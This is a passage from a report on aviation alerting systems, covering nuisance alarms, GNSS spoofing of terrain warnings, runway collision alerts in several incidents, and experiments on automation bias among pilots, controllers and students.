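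The evidence is firmer that false alarms lead people to disable or dismiss alerts. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined every short term conflict alert at a West African control centre from January to November 2023. Experts judged 313 of the 315 to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and the other 7 said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many, although there was only about one a day. No incident resulted, but the study included only two true alerts, too few to detect a weaker response to them. In the United States, investigators once found that staff had muffled an altitude warning speaker with paper and masking tape.

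### The altitude warning at Guam

The FAA itself had disabled the warning at Guam. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching the island at night when it struck Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, and the crew descended too early.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) attributes the accident mainly to how the captain briefed and flew the approach, and to the other two crew members' failure to check it. It lists the FAA's intentional inhibition of the altitude warning as a contributing factor. FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason for the inhibition. FlightGlobal more specifically cites nuisance alerts, but it describes controllers turning off only the sound.

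The controller had a second screen with a separate altitude warning that still worked. It used a simpler rule, and its alert appeared about six seconds before impact, too late to help. He had also stopped monitoring the flight after passing it to the tower, although the radar display beside him would have shown it crossing a checkpoint almost 800 feet too low.

Five years later the FAA's warning was on, but controllers still did not pass it to the crew. In December 2002 Philippine Airlines flight 110, an Airbus A330, descended towards the same hill. The approach controller's screen showed an altitude warning for 75 seconds while the aircraft lost about 1,000 feet. She heard the five-second tone but did nothing, because she believed a second tone would sound if the danger continued. She also told investigators that such alerts "go off all the time". The tower controller did not remember any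 alert.

The crew in 2002 finally climbed because of the ground proximity warning in the cockpit, which did not have to go through a control room. The aircraft hit power lines at the top of the hill and missed houses and the ground by about 30 feet. Controllers warned neither crew, because the alert was disabled in 1997 and unanswered in 2002.

### False terrain warnings from satellite interference

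Cockpit terrain warnings now have their own false alarm problem. The original ground proximity warning system used a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground directly below, so it could give little notice of a steep hill ahead. Its successor, called EGPWS or TAWS, also compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. According to IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025), this predictive part gets its position directly from satellite navigation. It can therefore be wrong even when the aircraft's other navigation equipment is right.

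Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and crews usually notice immediately. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver computes a false position, which may take crews longer to detect. If the false position is among mountains, the terrain warning system may sound a "pull up" alert over flat ground. If the aircraft is among mountains and the false position is at sea, the system may give no predictive warning. Designers can usually reduce missed alerts by accepting more false ones, but spoofing can cause both.

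ABC 17 News reported in 2026 that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day, citing Benoit Figuet, a researcher in Zurich. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at the avionics company Honeywell said that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He added that the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. That would be 300,000 a year, or about 820 a day, which is close to Figuet's figure, although his covers GPS interference in general. Neither figure is a count of false terrain warnings.

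The interference is concentrated near conflict zones. Ankara's airspace ranked first and the Emirates' second on a weekly list that EASA published on 25 November 2026. On 27 July 2025, a Boeing 737-800 flown by the airline Supernova had a double GPS failure and a "pull up" warning near Tel Aviv, according to RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again*.

A 2024 working group convened by OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and other operations staff, found that terrain warning systems did not work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returned. It called degraded terrain warnings its greatest safety concern and described the number of false alerts as "astounding". A crew could therefore be unable to rely on terrain warnings during an approach hours after leaving the affected area.

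### An unneeded climb or an ignored mountain

False "pull up" warnings have occurred in cruise, descent, approach and landing, and some crews have responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued on 3 July, notes that traffic alerts rank below "pull up" warnings. This order makes sense when the terrain threat is real, but after a false warning the crew may be climbing through other aircraft's altitudes while treating collision warnings as the lower priority. Interference may also affect the collision warnings themselves. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Vulnerabilities* (2024) mentions misleading traffic advisories from TCAS, which it calls "rare but worrying".

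The opposite danger is that crews stop believing the warning. Ron Hay, president of the pilots' federation IFALPA, told ABC 17 News that he feared pilots would become desensitised and lose trust in critical safety systems. His prediction is plausible given the research on other alarms, but it is not based on a measurement of pilots' behaviour.

A simple calculation shows how much doubt a crew can afford. In the symbols of the earlier decision rule, climbing is the better choice when

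p·M > (1 − p)·F

Suppose that ignoring a true warning always leads to a crash, and that one unneeded climb in 10,000 leads to an equally bad collision. The expected harm from an unneeded climb (F) is then 1/10,000 of the harm from ignoring a true warning (M), so the crew should climb if the probability that the warning is true (p) is above about 1 in 10,000. The crew should therefore follow every warning even if 999 in 1,000 are false.

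However, the probability p that a warning is genuine can be much lower in some places, and is sometimes zero. An aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet is above every mountain, so its crew can safely reject a terrain warning if they trust their altimeter. During a night approach in a valley, the crew should nearly always climb before judging whether the warning is genuine. This suggests that crews need a rule they can learn beforehand, based on altitude and location, more than they need encouragement to judge each warning on its merits.

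The official advice mostly covers preparation and communication. In its bulletin, EASA advises airlines to train crews to recognise interference, check their position against ground-based navigation aids, assess the effect on terrain warnings and follow the aircraft manufacturer's instructions. It asks manufacturers to supply those instructions. The recommendations are not mandatory and include no general rule for when a crew may disregard a "pull up" warning. According to ABC 17 News, the FAA's 2026 resource guide describes symptoms of interference such as a map that shows the aircraft miles from its true path.

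*GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, a 2024 document for pilots, also puts the manufacturer's procedure first. It warns that the terrain warning system still receives false GPS data after crews stop the flight management computer from using GPS. That step protects only the position the computer calculates, so a crew that has taken it might reasonably but wrongly think that a later "pull up" warning must be real.

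EASA has also introduced a radio call, explained in its *GNSS Phraseology*, for crews who climb after a warning they attribute to interference. They say "GNSS pull up", followed by their altitude and intentions. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems.) The controller can then warn nearby aircraft about the climb. This should reduce F, the harm done by an unneeded manoeuvre, although it does not prevent the manoeuvre itself, and nobody has to ignore a warning.

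### Thresholds, cross-checks, graded alerts and human judgement

The most direct way to reduce nuisance alerts is to raise alerts later. The FAA has considered shortening the look-ahead time of conflict alerts near airports from 40 seconds. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* reports that a preliminary 2018 field study suggested 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without reducing safety, and that researchers later tested shorter times in an eight-week simulation with controllers.

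Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which a radio exchange about a manoeuvre took 10.8 seconds on average, and an aircraft configured for landing took another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. After these 21 to 23 seconds or so are subtracted, a 40-second alert leaves the controller 17 to 19 seconds to notice the problem and choose a response, and a 30-second alert leaves only 7 to 9. The auto-recovery system on the F-16 can wait until its nuisance budget has almost run out because it doesn't need a radio exchange.

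Another option is to suppress alerts in places where they are usually wrong. After the Guam crash, the NTSB wanted the FAA to shrink its suppressed areas. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that leaving nuisance alerts on may be the greater risk. Their proposal that suppression should work like a snooze button is compatible with both positions. For example, a controller could silence an alert about a conflict 75 seconds away, and it would return if the aircraft came within 45 seconds of losing separation. At Guam, an alert that could be silenced for borderline cases but returned for an aircraft descending into the hill would have been far better than no alert.

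Graded alerts become more noticeable as the danger becomes more urgent. In the FAA team's example, a distant conflict produces only small flashing letters. As it gets closer, the aircraft's whole label turns red and a slow, low tone sounds. An imminent loss of separation brings faster flashing and a higher tone. Experiments suggest that such designs reduce the harm from false alerts, particularly when people are busy. The NTSB had asked for alerts that capture controllers' attention more reliably, but the FAA team warned that simply making them louder could increase irritation and distrust. Grading partly avoids this problem by reserving the loudest signal for the few urgent cases. It would not help much with spoofing, though, because a false position can make an aircraft appear to be seconds from hitting a mountain and trigger the highest grade.

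Cross-checks between sensors are more promising for spoofing. Many airliners carry inertial systems, which track movement without an outside signal. Their position estimates drift over time, but a sudden jump of many miles in the satellite position should still be noticeable. A computer could stop using data that disagree, as with the redesigned MCAS. Shutting down the whole terrain warning would repeat the mistake made at Guam, so a better design would switch to another position source, or tell the crew that the predictive part has failed and keep the warnings based on the radio altimeter. African Pilot's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risks of GNSS interference* lists fewer false terrain warnings among the plan's technical goals, along with portable spoofing detectors and faster recovery of GPS equipment.

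Combining data from different sensors badly can create more false alerts. At the West African centre, 258 of the 315 alerts arose because the system failed to match radar positions with the positions that aircraft broadcast. A single aircraft appeared as two, and the program warned that they might collide.

People filter alarms best when they have information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. Controllers often have both, since they know what they have told each pilot to do and can watch a conflict develop for a minute or more, whereas a crew that hears "pull up" at low altitude has neither. As with false RAs, crews are better able to use their judgment before they enter the area of interference, when they can check the manufacturer's procedure, the terrain and the safe altitudes. EASA supports tablet applications that help by showing recent interference along the route, although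 the maps are not fully up to date and cannot show whether a terrain warning system has recovered from earlier interference.

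## Runway collision alerts relayed by a controller

A conflict on a runway may last only 20 seconds, so controllers have much less time to judge an alert than they do for aircraft in flight. The controller can act only by radioing a warning to a pilot or driver, who must then stop or climb away in the time left.

The main American system for detecting such conflicts is ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), installed at 35 large airports. It combines radar, transponder signals and ADS-B, the position reports that aircraft broadcast, to show aircraft and vehicles on a map of the airport. The software predicts the paths of aircraft landing or taking off and of vehicles on the runways. If it predicts a conflict, a voice alert sounds in the tower, and text on the display identifies the runway and the aircraft. Eight other airports received a similar system, ASSC.

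The controller then has to notice the alert, understand it, choose an instruction, transmit it and make sure the right person understands it before the pilot starts to react.

### Nine seconds at Kennedy Airport

On the night of 13 January 2023, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 777 at New York's Kennedy Airport missed a turn while checking take-off figures. They taxied towards a runway where a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737 was starting its take-off. The times below come from the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024).

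| Local time | Seconds from alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:44:30 | −12 | The 737 starts to roll as the 777 turns towards the runway |
| 20:44:40 | −2 | The 777's nose crosses the hold line at 11 knots; the 737 is at 47 knots |
| 20:44:42 | 0 | ASDE-X announces "runway occupied" in the tower |
| 20:44:47 | 5 | The controller cancels the 737's take-off clearance |
| 20:44:50 | 8 | The 777's nose enters the runway; the 737 is 2,700 feet from the crossing at 94 knots |
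| 20:44:51 | 9 | The controller repeats the call; the 737's throttles move to idle |
| 20:44:53 | 11 | The 737 reaches its top speed of 105 knots |
| 20:45:02 | 20 | The 777 clears the runway; the 737 has slowed to 49 knots |
| 20:45:23 | 41 | The 737 stops 500 feet short of the crossing |

The controller took five seconds to look at the ASDE-X display, see which two aircraft were involved and make the call. The Delta crew took four seconds to respond. The NTSB considered the controller's response timely, and a much better one is hard to imagine.

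Even so, those five seconds took up a lot of runway, because the 737 was gaining nearly 5 knots every second. If its crew had received the alert directly and reacted as quickly as they did to the controller, the aircraft would have peaked at about 85 knots. With the same braking, it would have stopped roughly 1,800 feet short of the crossing instead of 500. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of a direct warning, because a crew has more to decide after a traffic alert than after a cancelled clearance.

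The NTSB concluded that the alert and the controller's prompt call likely prevented an accident. If the 737 had kept accelerating at the same rate, it would have reached the crossing about a second after the 777's tail cleared the runway. With a gap that small, we can't tell from a rough estimate whether they would have collided.

### Confusion at Boston and LaGuardia

On 20 June 2026 a controller in Boston cleared an American Airlines 737 to take off while a Delta A319 was approaching an intersecting runway. The American crew started to roll, received a warning that the aircraft was not set up correctly for take-off, and stopped to check. They decided the warning was probably false and set off again 23 seconds later. By then the controller believed they had departed and was watching a small aircraft that still had to leave the Delta flight's runway.

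ASDE-X raised an alert, according to the preliminary findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (2026), an independent archive. The controller heard it, looked out of the window and was confused, because the small aircraft was already leaving the runway. The paper strip for the American flight was not where he normally put it after giving a take-off clearance, so he thought he must not have cleared the flight. In his first call to the American crew, he asked where they were going.

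The Delta captain had been watching the other aircraft and already ordered a go-around. His crew began announcing the go-around eight seconds after the American aircraft started its second roll and five seconds before the controller's question. The two aircraft came within about 670 feet of each other. Two of the three tower staff interviewed remembered the alert sounding only after the go-around had begun, so the alert probably did not help prevent a collision.

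On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia struck a fire truck that was crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The tower had received no alert. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) explains that seven emergency vehicles had been waiting close together without transponders. Their radar returns kept merging and separating, so ASDE-X could not track them reliably enough to predict a conflict.

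One controller was transmitting on both the ground and tower frequencies while a colleague coordinated the response to another emergency. CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* cites a government source who said two controllers had left early that night. At 23:37:04, the controller told the truck to cross when the jet was about 4,400 feet from the crossing point. About eight seconds later, immediately after giving another aircraft a taxi instruction, the controller told the truck to stop.

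The truck was then roughly 400 feet from the runway and moving at little more than 10 miles per hour, so it could easily have stopped. But a crew member who heard "stop stop stop" did not know whom the call was for. He understood only when a later call named the truck. When the controller repeated the instruction at 23:37:20, the truck was just over 100 feet from the runway, travelling at 29 miles per hour. If the driver had taken one second to react, about 60 feet would have remained for braking. The collision occurred about four seconds after the second call.

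### The NTSB's request for direct warnings

The NTSB has made recommendations about runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, since 1973. In 1991 it asked for alerts to controllers, which led to ASDE-X. In 2000 it asked the FAA to require a system that would warn flight crews directly at every airport with scheduled passenger service.

The FAA replied in 2017 that it was installing runway status lights at some larger airports. In 2021 it reported that 20 airports had them, and said it was exploring direct alerts in cockpits but the necessary avionics did not yet exist. In October 2023 it described three new projects, all for controllers: traffic displays for towers without surface surveillance, an alert for aircraft lined up with the wrong runway, and a device to remind controllers that a runway is occupied or closed. The NTSB answered that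 these projects did not address the purpose of its recommendation, and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable.

After the Kennedy investigation, the NTSB replaced the old recommendation with three more specific ones. It asked the FAA to work with manufacturers on a cockpit system that warns of traffic on runways, taxiways and approach, to require the system on newly certificated airliner types, and to require airlines to retrofit existing aircraft with it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued for direct warnings because "every second matters" (NTSB, 2024).

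Approaching traffic was on the list because of a near-collision in Austin, Texas, in February 2023. In dense fog, a controller cleared a Southwest aircraft to take off in front of a FedEx aircraft that was about to land. The FedEx crew had realised that the runway was occupied and climbed away, but only after the two aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of each other. The tower had no surface detection equipment. NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision* says such equipment could have alerted the controller.

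The FAA has since concentrated on giving more towers displays of ground traffic. It stopped installing ASDE-X because of the cost, but by September 2026 it had deployed 100 of the cheaper displays and planned to equip 220 airports (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push*). These displays would help at an airport like Austin in fog, but they don't reduce the time a controller takes to relay an alert to pilots.

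### Red lights in the pavement

Runway status lights are red lights in the pavement that surveillance data switches on without any action by the controller. Runway entrance lights warn anyone on a taxiway that the runway is unsafe to enter, and take-off hold lights warn a crew lined up on the runway that it is unsafe to depart. Crews still need a clearance to proceed when the lights are off.

The entrance lights come on for a departing aircraft when it reaches about 30 knots and is accelerating hard enough, or when it reaches about 50 knots, whatever its acceleration. They go out at each crossing two or three seconds before the aircraft arrives, so controllers can keep traffic moving.

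At Kennedy, the red lights came on as the 777's nose crossed the hold line, too late for the crew to stop in a safe place. The captain saw them, did not know why they were on, and added power to get across. The 737 was moving at 47 knots when they came on, although the FAA's guide for pilots says simply that they come on at 30. The FAA found that the system had followed its standard logic. If the lights had come on at 30 knots, the 777 would have been about 70 feet short of the hold line, perhaps just enough room for an alert crew to stop. The NTSB asked the FAA to review the logic.

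The lights at LaGuardia came on even though ASDE-X could not follow the trucks, because the lights only need a track for the aircraft using the runway. They turned red 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck to cross and stayed red until it reached the runway's edge, but the truck drove past them. The preliminary report does not explain why. The crew had a spoken clearance that contradicted the lights, and they may have trusted the controller or not noticed the lights.

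In Boston, the take-off hold lights came on while the Delta flight was on final approach, but both American pilots said they did not see them. The preliminary findings do not give the exact time the lights came on, so the American aircraft may already have rolled past them.

These three cases show that a direct warning can come too late or go unheeded. They are poor evidence of how often the lights succeed, because investigators rarely see the successes.

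### Alerts in the cockpit

A cockpit alert is harder to miss than a light in the pavement because it can use sound and reach crews who are looking at their instruments. Honeywell's SURF-A is designed to give pilots spoken and visual alerts when they are on a collision course on or near a runway. Honeywell Aerospace (2026) announced in July that Aeromexico intended to install Honeywell's runway safety technology on more than 100 aircraft.

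The NTSB bases its case for direct cockpit alerts on reconstructed incidents rather than a record of airline use. The Kennedy incident strongly supports that case. When ASDE-X raised its alert, the 777's nose was still about 180 feet from the runway, and at 12 knots its crew could probably have stopped in about half that distance. The tower controller could not have told them to stop because they were still on the ground controller's frequency.

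LaGuardia is a weaker case because a cockpit system that relies on broadcasts cannot detect a truck that does not transmit. The truck's tablet could warn its crew when they approached a runway but could not detect an impending collision. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Honeywell and Phoenix's aviation department planned to study SURF-A for ground vehicles. ADS-B positions come from satellite navigation, so the interference that causes false terrain warnings could presumably cause false runway alerts too.

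In 2026, Congress considered requiring collision warning equipment, but a mandate was not imminent. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a bill that would give the FAA 45 days after enactment to begin negotiating a rule on collision mitigation systems, and the negotiating committee another 18 months to report. The bill responds to NTSB recommendations made in 2026, so the committee's deadline could not fall before the second half of 2027. A bill text from March, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), defines collision prevention technology as equipment that receives ADS-B, informs the crew about surrounding traffic and gives audible alerts. Equipment could apparently meet that definition without warning of runway conflicts.

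The FAA did act on a simpler NTSB proposal, which was to have crews read the runway number aloud from the signs. Doing this might have alerted the 777's crew to their mistake. In November 2026, the FAA recommended that charter and fractional-ownership operators have crews call out runway crossings, according to AIN's *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators* (2026).

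### Why keep the controller involved?

The best argument for relaying alerts through the tower is that a controller can see all the traffic and choose which aircraft should act. At Kennedy, the ground controller saw the 777 crossing and deliberately said nothing, because hearing its call sign might have made the crew slow down or stop on the runway. A cockpit alert could have had the same effect. If the 777 had stopped there, only the 737's 500-foot margin would have separated them. With the same braking, each further second of delay would have reduced that margin by about 330 feet.

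Direct warnings could also create a second conflict, for example if one crew goes around just as another, on a crossing runway, continues its take-off. TCAS avoids this in the air by coordinating the instructions it gives the two aircraft, but the runway alerts the NTSB recommends would only warn of traffic, leaving each crew to choose its response. A false alert might be fairly harmless on approach, where it leads to an unneeded go-around, but much more dangerous if it makes a crew reject a take-off at high speed.

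The controller's wider view is a good reason to alert the controller as well as the crews, but it doesn't justify making the crews wait. That view is also less reliable than the argument assumes. The Boston controller misunderstood the situation, and at LaGuardia the display showed two targets where there were seven vehicles. A sensible compromise would be to warn a taxiing crew while they can still stop short of the runway, and to leave later decisions to the controller where time allows.

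### Automatic braking on the ground

A still more direct approach would be for the aircraft to brake itself. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a proposed emergency braking system that detects "No Entry" signs. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for a sign. The system confirms a sign only if enough of the last 12 images appear to contain one. It can then alert the crew or activate the brakes.

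The distance needed to stop is

d = v·(t(detection) + t(reaction)) + v²/(2a)

where v is the taxiing speed and a is the deceleration. The design assumes a top speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a detection distance of up to 85 metres. The pilot's reaction uses 46 metres and the braking uses 20, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. If the brakes came on without waiting for the pilot, the system would have about 4.2 seconds. It could use the extra time to examine more images before acting, which should reduce false detections.

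Pai's safety analysis covers the alert but not the braking function. It treats loss of the alert as a minor failure because pilots are supposed to be watching for the signs, and it allows at most one such loss per 1,000 flight hours. Automatic braking would need its own analysis, since a false detection could stop the aircraft abruptly while cabin crew are standing.

Recognising "No Entry" signs would not have prevented the incident at Kennedy, because aircraft routinely cross the runway where the 777 did. A braking system for that situation would need data on whether the runway was in use. It would also need a point past which it would not brake, so that it never stopped an aircraft in the path of another.

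## Experiments on whether people who approve catch wrong proposals

Requiring the crew's approval instead of braking automatically leaves the decision with them, but the check is only as reliable as their judgment. They can accept a proposal they should have refused (a wrong approval) or refuse one they should have accepted (a wrong rejection). In the decision rule from the first section, the rates of these errors are 1 − r and w, respectively. Most of the experimental evidence concerns wrong approvals, which are easier to study because an experimenter can plant a bad proposal in a simulation and count the people who accept it.

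### What pilots prefer and what they notice

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* and found that they strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent over automation that acts unless vetoed or full automation. The main reason pilots gave was control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when time was short, when they were busy or when the task was not very critical, which is broadly consistent with the decision rule.

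In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. Pilots who can't predict what the computer will do may not know what they are agreeing to when they consent to its actions.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether 30 Boeing 757 pilots would catch wrong proposals before approving them. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control, which the aircraft's automation would carry out if the pilot consented. Every descent contained a different conflict between the pilot's goals and what the clearance or the automation would do. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead.

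Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. A goal conflict is an error in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's present one. An implementation conflict occurs when the clearance is reasonable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

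Time pressure made detection worse. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) reviews research that probably explains why. People under time pressure use less information, give extra weight to whatever seems most important and tend to settle on one strategy. A hurried pilot may therefore confirm that the new altitude or runway is correct without looking for side effects.

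Misplaced trust also contributed. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found poorer detection among pilots with high trust in air traffic control, who presumably saw less reason to question a clearance. Low trust in the automation also went with poorer detection, perhaps because pilots who distrusted it had used it less and knew less about what it would normally do. If so, telling pilots to be more suspicious of automation would not be enough.

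These were qualified pilots using a type of automation they knew, so the results are more relevant to airline flying than most laboratory work. However, every descent included a conflict, and crews meet conflicts far less often in service. The pilots still missed conflicts, even though they had more reason to expect them than on an ordinary flight.

### Consequences that the display did not show

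A pilot can approve a change without knowing it, for example when a controller moves an arriving aircraft to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway in the flight management computer, the computer on the Boeing 757 and some other types also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers had assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, where the old limits would not apply. Those limits still apply when the new runway is parallel, and the controller expects the crew to meet them.

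According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the readings that should confirm what they expect. This efficiently verifies that the computer has done what they asked, but it is a poor way to discover anything else the computer has done. The pilot in this example would look for the new runway, find it and be satisfied.

The information needed to detect an error may be several menus away, so the pilot first has to suspect a problem and then remember which page shows it. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page, which was full of similar-looking numbers, still missed the error.

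Better feedback should help with this kind of conflict. Automated systems often show a lot about what they are doing but little about why, so a pilot cannot tell whether the computer's actions fit the purpose of an instruction. A prompt that listed the altitude limits about to disappear would give the pilot something specific to reject, unlike a button that only confirmed the new runway.

Similar misunderstandings have contributed to accidents. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to enter a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Before the 1995 crash near Cali, the crew accepted an unexpected straight-in approach, which left them short of time. They typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer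 selected a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost completely around, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice.

### False engine fires

Pilots may not look for evidence against a proposal even when it is easy to find. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On one trip, the crew alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they had been reminded before flying that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

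The same pilots knew the right procedure but did not follow it. They wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

A fire message in cruise normally leaves time to glance at a few other readings, and the pilots' own answers suggest that they would have decided differently if they had looked. This weakens the argument for shutting down the engine as a precaution. An airliner can fly with one engine out, while an engine fire can destroy it, so shutting down a healthy engine may be better than ignoring a real fire. The same argument favours climbing after a doubtful terrain warning.

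Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. Using a paper checklist takes longer, but it makes the pilot look at the evidence.

*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested whether making pilots accountable reduces automation bias. Giving some pilots of screen-based cockpits extra reason to feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other readings and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only in a later analysis, and it does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be both more thorough and more inclined to feel responsible.

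The pilots were also likely to falsely remember seeing the confirming signs they expected. An investigator who relies on a crew's account of why they approved an action may therefore overestimate how much the crew checked.

### Counting both kinds of error

Linda Skitka's study for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, estimates both wrong approvals and failures to act on correct prompts in an experiment with 80 undergraduates. In a simplified flying task, the students used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned, watched a map and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had a computer aid that told them when to press and which button to use, while the others had only the gauges and the map.

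The task included 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88, gave no prompt for 6 and gave a wrong prompt for the other 6. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The averages were:

| Event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events for which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events among the 6 for which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
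| Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |

The students followed 65% of the wrong prompts. They also failed to respond correctly to about 6% of the right ones, so they wrongly rejected at most that share. Some of those failures were probably slips or late responses by students busy with the joystick rather than deliberate refusals.

Correct prompts were far more common than wrong ones, so despite the gap between 6% and 65%, each student on average blocked about two wrong actions and lost about five right ones. Compared with letting the computer press the buttons itself, having students check its prompts would have reduced harm only if a wrong press did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a missed one. This ignores any loss from delay, which would weaken the case for approval.

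Students with the aid were right on 88.67 of the 100 events and those without it on 83.68, so the aid helped overall even though it introduced new errors. But the aid alone would have been right on 88. Students contributed mostly by noticing events the aid had missed, and having the aid made them worse at this.

The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were right, when 94% were, so they did not follow wrong prompts out of a belief that the aid was nearly perfect. A student who expects about one prompt in five to be wrong and still doesn't check the gauge has a problem with effort or attention as much as with trust. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more wrong prompts.

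### A second person, a reminder and a warning

In airliners, a second pilot should be able to catch the first pilot's wrong approvals. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether more than one decision-maker reduces automation bias. The experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems to represent a co-pilot's other work.

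The pairs followed as many wrong prompts as the students who worked alone. One possible reason, based on earlier research, is that people often put less effort into a shared task. The arithmetic may also have kept the second student from watching closely, although real co-pilots have other work too. A parallel simulation at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but no pilots flew alone for comparison, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

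Skitka also tried two simpler remedies. In one, half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt, which made no difference. Because the word appeared with both right and wrong prompts, the students couldn't use it to decide which ones to doubt, and they could easily learn to ignore it.

The other remedy was training. Students who learned that they could check the prompts followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check them followed 55%, and those who also learned about automation bias and the two errors it causes followed 43%. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. No kind of training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

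Explaining the bias cut wrong approvals by about a third, but the students still accepted more than 40% of bad proposals shortly afterwards. The experiment did not test whether the explanation also made them reject more correct proposals. That would matter in the cockpit, where a pilot who has learned to doubt the computer might hesitate over a real collision warning.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's one-third reduction fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but would still be valuable if it lasted. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency (insufficient monitoring of automation) occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Approvers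 are therefore likely to check least when they are busy, which is when William Rouse argued that people most need automatic help.

### Controllers with an imperfect aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called free flight, in which crews would choose more of their own routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, with an inaccurate aid, controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

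Because this result covers only one conflict, it cannot show how often controllers would miss others. It suggests that experience alone does not keep people from depending on an aid, and it is consistent with the students' results, in which the aid helped as long as it was correct.

Controllers can also err by rejecting good advice. The European MUFASA project, whose work contributed to Westin (2017), *Strategic Conformance*, studied this by recording how controllers resolved conflicts by hand and later showing them what appeared to be a computer's recommendations. Half of these were the controller's own earlier solutions. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than different ones, without knowing the solutions' source. Some rejections therefore seem to reflect a preference for a familiar method more than a fault in the proposal. Matching the aid to each controller could reduce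 these rejections, but it would probably also make controllers less likely to notice when a familiar-looking solution is wrong.

An open-ended veto also requires the controller to judge when to object, whereas a request for consent at least comes at a definite moment. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would manage their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through situations under these rules. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify restricting an aircraft, but if they waited for better evidence, they had little time left to solve the problem.

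### More help, worse recovery

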